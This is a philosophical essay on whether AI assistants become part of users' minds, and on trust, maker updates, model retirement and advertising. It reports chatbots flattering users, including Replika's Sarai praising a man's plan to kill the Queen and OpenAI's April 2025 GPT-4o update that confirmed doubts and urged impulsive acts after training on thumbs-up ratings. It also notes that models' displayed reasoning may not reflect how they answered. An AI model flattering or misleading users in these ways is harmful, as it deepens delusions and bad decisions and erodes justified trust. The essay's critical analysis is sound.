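Heersmink and colleagues think it is hard for people to trust a chatbot to the right degree, because the ease of the conversation encourages trust while the chatbot's hidden workings make it difficult to find out whether that trust is deserved. Some of their examples are out of date. One chatbot they tested in 2023 dated the Mona Lisa to 1815 and couldn't identify the source of its information. Assistants can now search the web and link to pages that users can check, but users still can't see why an assistant gave more weight to one page than another.

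Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that asking the assistant to explain itself helps less than one would hope. They used problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an argument about the problems but not enough to solve them. Each participant saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. There were five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer.

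In every group, between 41 and 47 per cent of the answers people accepted were wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had accepted answers at random. The published figures imply that people accepted about 58 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw an argument in favour, 54 per cent when they saw no explanation and 47 per cent when they saw both sides. With so few people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The overall rate at which people accepted wrong answers is more informative because these participants, unlike Shaw and Nave's, were specifically asked to catch errors and were paid for doing so.

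Palod and colleagues call the reasoning text and the one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative". They also stress that the reasoning a model displays need not accurately reflect how it reached its answer. So a user who reads the explanation carefully and believes she has seen for herself why the answer is right may only have become more willing to accept it. To use her own judgment, she needs something to compare the explanation with, such as what she knows about her father's street.

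### Brains are opaque too

A defender of the extended mind can reply that the brain is also opaque and sometimes wrong. Asked how she knows that the museum is on 53rd Street, Inga can only say that she remembers it. She has no idea how her brain stored or retrieved the address, and her memory sometimes fails. By the parity principle, if opacity and error don't exclude Inga's memory from her mind, they shouldn't exclude an assistant either. Heersmink and colleagues accept the premise that human thinking can be opaque, and add that most people cannot follow the reasoning of the experts they rely on.

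The reply is right about what can be part of a mind, but it does less to justify trust. Inga has used her memory all her life, so she may have learned that it is good with streets and bad with dates. A weak memory also often comes with a feeling of doubt. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that people, though far from perfect, usually know the limits of their competence better than language models do. It cites a 2024 study in which models' stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not their answers were right. Newer models may do better, but a user has to find out whether hers does, and she can't judge that from how fluent its answers are.

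People rely on human experts without seeing their reasoning. Heersmink and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who listed signs a layperson can use to judge an expert: how well she argues, whether other experts agree with her, what they think of her, her past record, and her interests and biases. Some of these signs transfer to an assistant. Others transfer poorly, since a good record in medicine may be weak evidence of accuracy on a subject that was rare in the training data, and even the people who build a model can't vouch for each of its answers. Still, anyone can compare an answer with what she already knows or with another source.

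Opacity also doesn't settle whose judgment something is. An experienced estate agent's snap judgment is her own even if she can't explain it. If engineers gave the brother a complete and accurate account of how his adviser works, but he kept obeying the adviser, he still wouldn't have a judgment of his own. The account would help him form one only if he used it.

Heersmink and colleagues recommend that chatbots cite their sources, indicate how certain their answers are and remind users of the chatbots' limits. They acknowledge that this interrupts the flow of conversation. These interruptions would make an assistant safer to rely on, but they would also weaken the case for counting it as part of the user's mind, because relying on it would be less like remembering.

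### Consulted, not extended

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) argues that a language model used well does not meet the classical conditions: "it is consulted, not extended." Otto doesn't check his notebook, but people should check a language model's answers.

The argument has the same form as Record and Miller's about navigation phones and can be answered in the same ways. A defender can drop the requirement of automatic endorsement, as Chalmers's remarks on the four conditions allow. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* itself uses the term "AI extenders" instead, on the ground that this idea doesn't require automatic endorsement. That is only partly true, because Vold and Hernández-Orallo count trust among the things that make coupling close, and they ask, among other things, whether the user rarely doubts what the tool tells her. A user who checks everything could still have an AI extender,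 but a less tightly coupled one than a user who checks nothing.

The slogan also treats all answers alike, but a person can use the same adviser well by believing it at once on a small question, such as the sofa, and checking its answer on a large one, such as the house. The adviser would then be part of the person's extended mind for the small question but only a source they consult for the large one.

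Supporters of the extended-mind reply wanted to reassure people who worry that AI advisers replace judgment. But even if the slogan holds for important questions, the reassurance would cover only those who, like the credulous driver, trust answers they ought to check.

### Delusions formed with a chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, a companion on the chatbot app Replika. He believed he was an assassin of the Sith, an order of villains in the Star Wars films. Sarai replied that it was impressed, called his plan wise and assured him that he was well trained. Doctors found that he had psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

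Osler argues that Chail's delusion was distributed, meaning that it took shape and persisted across him and the chatbot, Sarai, together. On Osler's account, Chail used Sarai to record and develop his plans, as he might once have used a journal, but he also treated it as somebody whose opinion counted. He asked whether it still loved him now that it knew he was an assassin, and it said that it did. Unlike a journal, Sarai could agree with him, and its agreement may have made a private fantasy feel like a reality that he shared with someone.

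Chail's case meets the tests of integration very well. The chatbot was on his phone, he talked to it for weeks, it adapted to him, and he seems to have believed what it told him about his readiness. Each side's messages shaped the other's, as Palermos's test requires. He also meets the condition of past endorsement better than the woman with the house does, because he brought the central belief to the conversation himself. None of this made his thinking sounder, because the more closely the chatbot fitted its replies to him, the less they contained that could correct him.

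People with delusions often don't act on them, and Osler only speculates that Sarai's approval helped turn Chail's belief into an attempt on the Queen's life. A supporter of the embedded view could also describe everything that happened as the chatbot encouraging him from outside, and Osler accepts that the dangers are much the same on that description. The dangers also extend to people who are not already ill. Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, reported that long conversations with ChatGPT left him convinced that he was trapped in a false reality.

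The chatbot didn't give Chail the belief that he was an assassin or the wish for revenge, so it would be misleading to say that it replaced his judgment. But it didn't challenge that judgment, as almost anyone else would have. Osler expects this problem to be hard to fix, because an assistant depends on its users for what it knows about their lives. For example, Osler describes asking the chatbot Claude how to recover an inheritance that Osler's mother was hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepted the story and suggested talking to her, looking into Swiss law and hiring a lawyer.

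The careful sister could run into the same difficulty. She checks her assistant's list of recent sales, but if she also tells it that her brother is trying to cheat her over the house, it may help her write a firm letter to his solicitor. A cousin who has known them both for thirty years would probably ask why she thinks so.

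## An assistant that its maker can change

An assistant may also start agreeing with people because its maker has changed it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes how an update to the model GPT-4o led it to flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update went out on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that steer the model, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

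OpenAI did not intend to make the model flatter users. In one stage of training, the company has a model write answers, scores them on several measures, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the combined changes in the update weakened the main measure, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback.

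The company's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured flattery, and the company released it. The company didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

In August OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that when a user's account received GPT-5, it lost the older models without a notice period, and old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular complaint on Reddit: "4o wasn't just a tool for me." Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice"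 before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, cite an estimate of 800,000 people affected. GPT-5.1, designed partly in response to people who missed GPT-4o, lasted only until 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

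OpenAI has meanwhile begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT, first in the United States in February 2026 and by August in countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan. The adverts appear to adults on the free plan and a low-cost one. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that adverts "do not influence the answers", that they are labelled, and that advertisers never see users' conversations. OpenAI itself uses those conversations to choose adverts, matching them to the current topic and the user's past chats. In September, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, it began testing agents sponsored by businesses, which users can talk to after clicking on an advert. A woman who asks ChatGPT about selling her late father's house could see an advert for a firm that buys houses for cash, click on it, and end up discussing the price with the firm's agent.

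### Rivals, strangers and the notebook

As Record and Miller present it, Kim Sterelny's objection that other people can tamper with a notebook rests on an argument from evolution. Many organisms store information in their surroundings, and because rivals can gain by sabotaging it, the organisms have to guard it. They rarely have to guard their senses or memory in this way, because natural selection has made those reliable. Sterelny concluded that outside resources are not part of an organism's cognitive system.

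Other people can change an assistant far more easily than they can change a notebook. GPT-4o probably became more flattering partly because strangers had clicked thumbs-up on agreeable answers, so the advice a woman received about her father's house could depend on what other people enjoyed reading. A person can guard against rivals by asking who would gain from deceiving her, but that question would not have helped in April, because the company was trying to please its users, not sabotage them.

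Clark replied that inner channels can be deceived too, as magic tricks show. But his concession about notebooks that their owners come to doubt implies that an assistant's claim to be part of a user's mind depends on whether she knows it has changed. If she learns that it changed overnight, she will probably become wary, and its claim will weaken. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates, which is plainly better for users, but by Clark's standard the assistant's claim would stay as strong as before if an update were kept secret.

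### When tampering is routine

Clark and Chalmers did not think the mere possibility of tampering stops Otto from believing what is in his notebook, since accidents can happen to brains as well. They left open what he believes after someone has changed an entry. They doubted that belief requires past endorsement partly because a person might acquire beliefs when someone tampers with her memory.

In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink imagine an intruder who changes "53rd Street" to "43rd Street" in Otto's notebook while he sleeps. The next time Otto wants to visit the museum, he will go to 43rd Street. They say that the intruder seems to have changed one of Otto's standing beliefs. The first three trust-and-glue conditions support them, since Otto uses the notebook just as he did before. Only the past-endorsement condition, which Clark dropped, gives a reason to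 disagree, because Otto never accepted the new address.

An intruder like this is unlikely, but the maker of an assistant already has access. Otto's notebook would be comparable if the stationer who sold it to him kept a key to his flat and came in every few weeks, while he slept, to revise the entries. Otto would have agreed to this in a contract he didn't read, and most of the revisions would be improvements, such as new addresses for shops that had moved. Revision by the maker is part of how OpenAI's assistant normally works. The company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and its *Model Release Notes* describe further changes to its models' tone and style in 2026.

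A defender can say that the conditions require only that Otto has, on any given morning, a notebook that he consults and believes. But a standing belief is supposed to last until its owner forgets it or finds a reason to change it, and what Otto believes next month now depends on the stationer, even for the entries the stationer leaves alone. Inga's memories also fade and become distorted without her permission, but nobody decides how. Clark and Chalmers compared accidents to a notebook with accidents to a brain, and that comparison doesn't cover someone who can change the entries deliberately.

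The April update also went deeper than changing an entry, because it made the assistant agree more readily with whatever a user proposed. Clowes and colleagues report that the philosopher J. Adam Carter distinguishes two kinds of manipulation in extended minds, adding beliefs and deleting them. The update did not have to do either, since a user's saved notes could stay exactly as they were. It was more like giving Otto a drug that makes every idea seem good than like rewriting his entry.

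### Changes that users would want

Many changes are welcome, however. Clowes and colleagues describe a fan who gets her facts about women's basketball from an app that has become part of how she thinks. The maker finds and repairs a fault that sometimes produces wrong answers. If the app was part of her mind, the maker has altered her beliefs without asking, but she would hardly object, and might well complain if the maker had left the fault alone. Security updates raise the same difficulty. If she refuses an update, the app may stop working, so asking for her consent may not give her much choice.

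Asking also requires the maker to know who she is and how to reach her, but her privacy might be best protected if the maker knows neither. Palermos has proposed that only the person herself should have access to the information in her extended mind. Clowes and colleagues point out that a company cannot follow this rule until it knows which of its stored files are part of somebody's mind. That depends on how often she consults them and how much she trusts them, and the company would have to watch her to find out.

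Their third concern is agency, a person's ability to direct her own life. They imagine a man who decides to diet. His assistant has learned from years of orders that he likes takeaway food, so it keeps showing him special offers and one evening has a pizza delivered. If he gives in often enough, its picture of him will stay accurate because it has helped to keep him that way. But people also use fitness trackers to change themselves, by setting a goal and following their progress. Clowes and colleagues think that such devices can become part of how a person governs herself. A tracker helps its user pursue a goal that she set and can change, while the dieter's assistant reinforces habits he is trying to give up.

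### The right to dismiss an adviser

Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes adding a fourth condition to the three that Clark kept. Maintainability is "the necessary maintenance of the working cognitive system". It requires the person to keep evaluating whether the outside part is still reliable, trustworthy and accessible, and to expel it if it is not. Oliveira reasons that the other conditions would make no sense if the person applied them only on the first day, because a resource that deserved trust then might not deserve it a year later.

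Oliveira mainly worries that AI systems will change people's goals and preferences, perhaps without anyone intending it, and cites research suggesting that music recommendations can shift listeners' tastes. To prevent the AI from taking over the evaluation as well, designers would have to make it subordinate to the human and give it an off switch before anyone integrates it into their thinking. Oliveira advises people to wait to do this until they understand AI better.

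The condition also covers changes made by the maker, but it might well have failed in April 2025, because it relies on the user's own evaluation and the users who tried the flattering version before its launch liked it. If an adviser starts telling a woman that her plans are excellent, she may well conclude that its judgment has improved. She would do better to compare its answers with something outside the conversation, but then she would no longer be endorsing them automatically.

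Requiring maintainability also holds things outside the head to a stricter standard than memory, since nobody expects Inga to keep reviewing her memory or to be able to switch it off. Oliveira could reasonably answer that Inga's memory has no maker who can revise it. But an off switch only lets users stop using an assistant, so it couldn't help the people who wanted to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it.

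### Reko, Jari and Sari

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe three people who end up worse off after using AI extenders. Reko is busy with work and children, so he installs an assistant that plans his days, drafts his messages and sometimes tells him to drop a task. After a while, his decisions come from the device. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes shows him vivid events that never happened, and he comes to base moral decisions on them. Sari is tired of the effort of being good and leaves hard moral choices to a "moral enhancer". She still behaves admirably at first, but she gradually loses the will to follow the device because its promptings don't feel like her own.

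Telakivi and colleagues count someone as a moral agent if she can choose freely, use moral reasons to work out what she ought to do, and act on her conclusion. Reko loses the first ability, Jari the second and Sari the third. Riku cannot tell when he has upset people, but a helmet that reads faces and voices lets him take their feelings into account. We readily say that Riku and his helmet together form a moral agent. We are more inclined to say that Reko is an agent whose device gets in his way, even though it may be just as closely integrated as Riku's.

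They explain the difference by separating the parts of a person's cognition from the parts of the person as an agent. Reko's assistant might belong to the process that produces his decisions without belonging to him as the one who decides. The case of Theodore similarly suggested that something can be in a mind without being its owner's judgment. But we can't draw the distinction just by counting helpful devices as part of the agent and excluding harmful ones. Reko's assistant served him well at first, and it would be odd if it had stopped being part of him as an agent without changing at all. Harmful things can also belong to a person, as a man's bad temper does even though it weakens his control over what he does.

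Taking away a maker's power to change a device after selling it would remove only some of the danger, because none of these stories depends on it. Reko's assistant does what he installed it to do, Jari's enhancer malfunctions, and Sari wanted to hand over her moral choices. All three would probably recover if they gave up their devices, though Telakivi and colleagues warn that such devices may be addictive and that unused abilities can fade.

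### Outside the mind, or inside it and altered

OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025. For someone who had spent a year consulting the model about everything and believing its answers, the change can be described in two ways. One is that the model was part of her, so the company altered her mind when it changed the model. The other is that the company's control over the model shows it was always the company's product and never part of her.

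The first reading is too strong if it means that nothing under outside control can belong to a mind. A stranger could change Inga's mood by drugging her drink, but her brain would still be hers. A more modest version is plausible. Unlike Inga's memory, an assistant is connected to its user only through her use of it. If a company has more control than she does over what the assistant will tell her tomorrow, her use of it is a weak basis for calling it part of her.

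The second reading has an unwelcome implication about responsibility. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruiter who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate against some job applicants. If the system is a tool, we look first to its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and she seems responsible for them. Likewise, if the April version encouraged a man to send his employer a furious letter, then on the second reading the encouragement seems to have been his own.

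The maker's ability to change an assistant also weakens the reassurance that the extended-mind argument was supposed to offer the person an AI agent works for. If her adviser's reasoning is her own, a company can change her reasoning overnight without telling her, and an obedient agent will then carry out whatever she decides.

### Assault, mental data and cognitive liberty

Several philosophers have drawn legal and moral conclusions from the second reading. Clark and Chalmers wrote in 1998 that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes have "the same moral significance as interfering with their person." Palermos and Carter went further in 2016, as Palermos recalls in Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023). They argued that if the extended-mind thesis is true, damaging a device that a person has integrated into her thinking, or installing malicious software on it,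 could literally be assault. Chalmers has said much the same about stealing a smartphone. Vold and Hernández-Orallo say that, on a strict reading of the thesis, changing an AI extender is comparable to changing a brain, so its maker needs the user's informed consent before updating it, discontinuing it or looking at its data.

The GPT-4o episodes show how demanding this would be. The flattering update would have needed the consent of everybody who had integrated the model into their thinking, and so would its withdrawal four days later. Waiting for consent to the withdrawal would have left people with an assistant that encouraged their worst impulses. Surgeons can stop an unconscious patient's bleeding without permission, so a sensible rule would presumably allow urgent repairs. But the maker would then decide which changes to somebody's mind are repairs, and in April the company thought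 the original update was an improvement.

Retiring a model raises a different problem. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on a few people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to depend on it. The company then redesigns the app for millions of others and can no longer afford to maintain the first version. Weighing total benefits against harms might favour the redesign, but a strict rule against damaging anyone's mind would forbid it. OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying it wanted to improve the models most people use. If GPT-4o was part of its remaining users' minds, that justification is poor, because it is wrong to remove one person's mental faculty to improve someone else's.

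But many of those users do not seem to have lost a part of themselves. The person who wrote the Reddit complaint praised the model's "warmth and understanding", and people don't usually speak of their own memory that way. The complaint sounds more like losing a friend. Others told the company they needed time to move their creative work to another model, which is closer to losing an ability.

Palermos's claim about data goes further than most privacy law. He calls the information in an integrated device "mental data" and argues that it may deserve the same protection as information in a brain. The law might forbid anyone else to read it under any circumstances, or require companies to design devices so that nobody else can. He admits that this could hinder police trying to prevent a terrorist attack, and that deciding which devices count would be hard. By his standard, when OpenAI uses someone's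 past chats to choose adverts for her, it is looking through her mind for things to sell her, even if no advertiser sees the chats. In *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) asks what it means to rent part of one's mind from a company by the month and find adverts there. He concludes that the public should own such technologies in common.

Cognitive liberty, the right of people to govern their own minds, is a broader idea and doesn't depend on where minds end. Bye and Kuhlmann appeal to it on behalf of people who form attachments to AI systems. They report that when GPT-4o's users objected to its retirement, others treated the objections as symptoms of dependence instead of listening to what the users said they had lost. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that companies and regulators may warn people about what a system does, but they object to institutions telling competent adults, without good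 grounds, that they have misunderstood their own experience. This is a fair complaint, but a right to decide what an experience meant doesn't give anybody a right to have a company keep a particular model running.

People who hold the embedded view can also condemn most of the same conduct. Stealing a blind man's cane is much worse than stealing an umbrella of the same price, and we can say so without deciding whether the cane is part of his body. The law could set a heavier penalty for wiping Otto's notebook than for ordinary vandalism because of what it does to Otto. Clowes and colleagues expect many questions about privacy and autonomy to remain whichever view is right.

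### Parents and makers

The obvious reply is that other people shape every mind. Suppose the woman's parents taught her to distrust estate agents. She didn't choose her parents or the stories they told her, but we would still call the distrust hers. If outside influence made a judgment somebody else's, hardly anyone would have judgments of their own.

This is right about where judgments come from, but it doesn't justify the maker's continuing control. Her parents could teach her to distrust estate agents when she was ten, but they can't revise that distrust when she is forty, and by then she has met some honest agents and may have changed her mind. They also gave her reasons she could understand. They told her about commissions, and she can ask whether a particular agent earns one. The April update gave users no reason to think better of their plans. It changed the assistant that was helping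 them weigh their reasons, and they couldn't argue with the change because they didn't know about it. It also changed the assistant in the same direction throughout a service that 500 million people used every week, whereas people raised with one family's prejudices usually meet people raised with different ones.

Some upbringings are more like the maker's control. A sect may forbid its members to read anything else and correct their opinions every week for as long as they live. But people do begin to doubt whether such a member's opinions are her own, so the comparison supports the objection. Other updates are more like good teaching. If a new version of an assistant points out a tax rule that the old one missed, and the woman looks up the rule and sees that it applies to her, the maker has influenced her judgment without taking it over.

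### A model on one's own computer

A user could avoid this problem by running a model that its maker can't change. Stronge takes up the philosopher Seth Lazar's proposal for AI systems that run on people's own devices, under their full control, and deal with the online world on their behalf. Stronge adds that users should be able to customise these systems and see how they work, and that neither companies nor politicians should be able to interfere with them. He also suggests that a public AI agency, like a public health service, could provide them. But if the agency could still revise the systems, it would have the same power over users' assistants that the company had.

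A model stored on the woman's own computer escapes the main objection. It stays the same until she replaces it, and nobody can withdraw it or put adverts in it. If it also stores her conversations on her computer, no company can read them. In these respects it is like Otto's paper notebook. A thief or her brother might still tamper with it, but this is only a possibility, of the kind that Clark and Chalmers thought harmless.

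A person who downloads a model and runs it herself is still influenced by its maker through the model's training. If she had copied a model like the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, her copy would not have received later changes, including the one that removed the flattery. She would have to find such faults herself or trust someone else to find and correct them. Few people could find them alone, and the model's workings would be as hidden from her as before. Relying on someone else would again give another party the power to change her assistant, although she could choose whom to trust and refuse a particular change.

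Control over the model also lets her make it worse herself. If she is tired of hearing that the roof lowers the value of her father's house, she can instruct the model to be more encouraging. She would then have made its answers flattering without any outsider interfering with her mind.

Her brother could download the same model, keep it unchanged for twenty years and do whatever it recommends. No company could alter it, but he would be no closer to judging for himself whether to sell the house.
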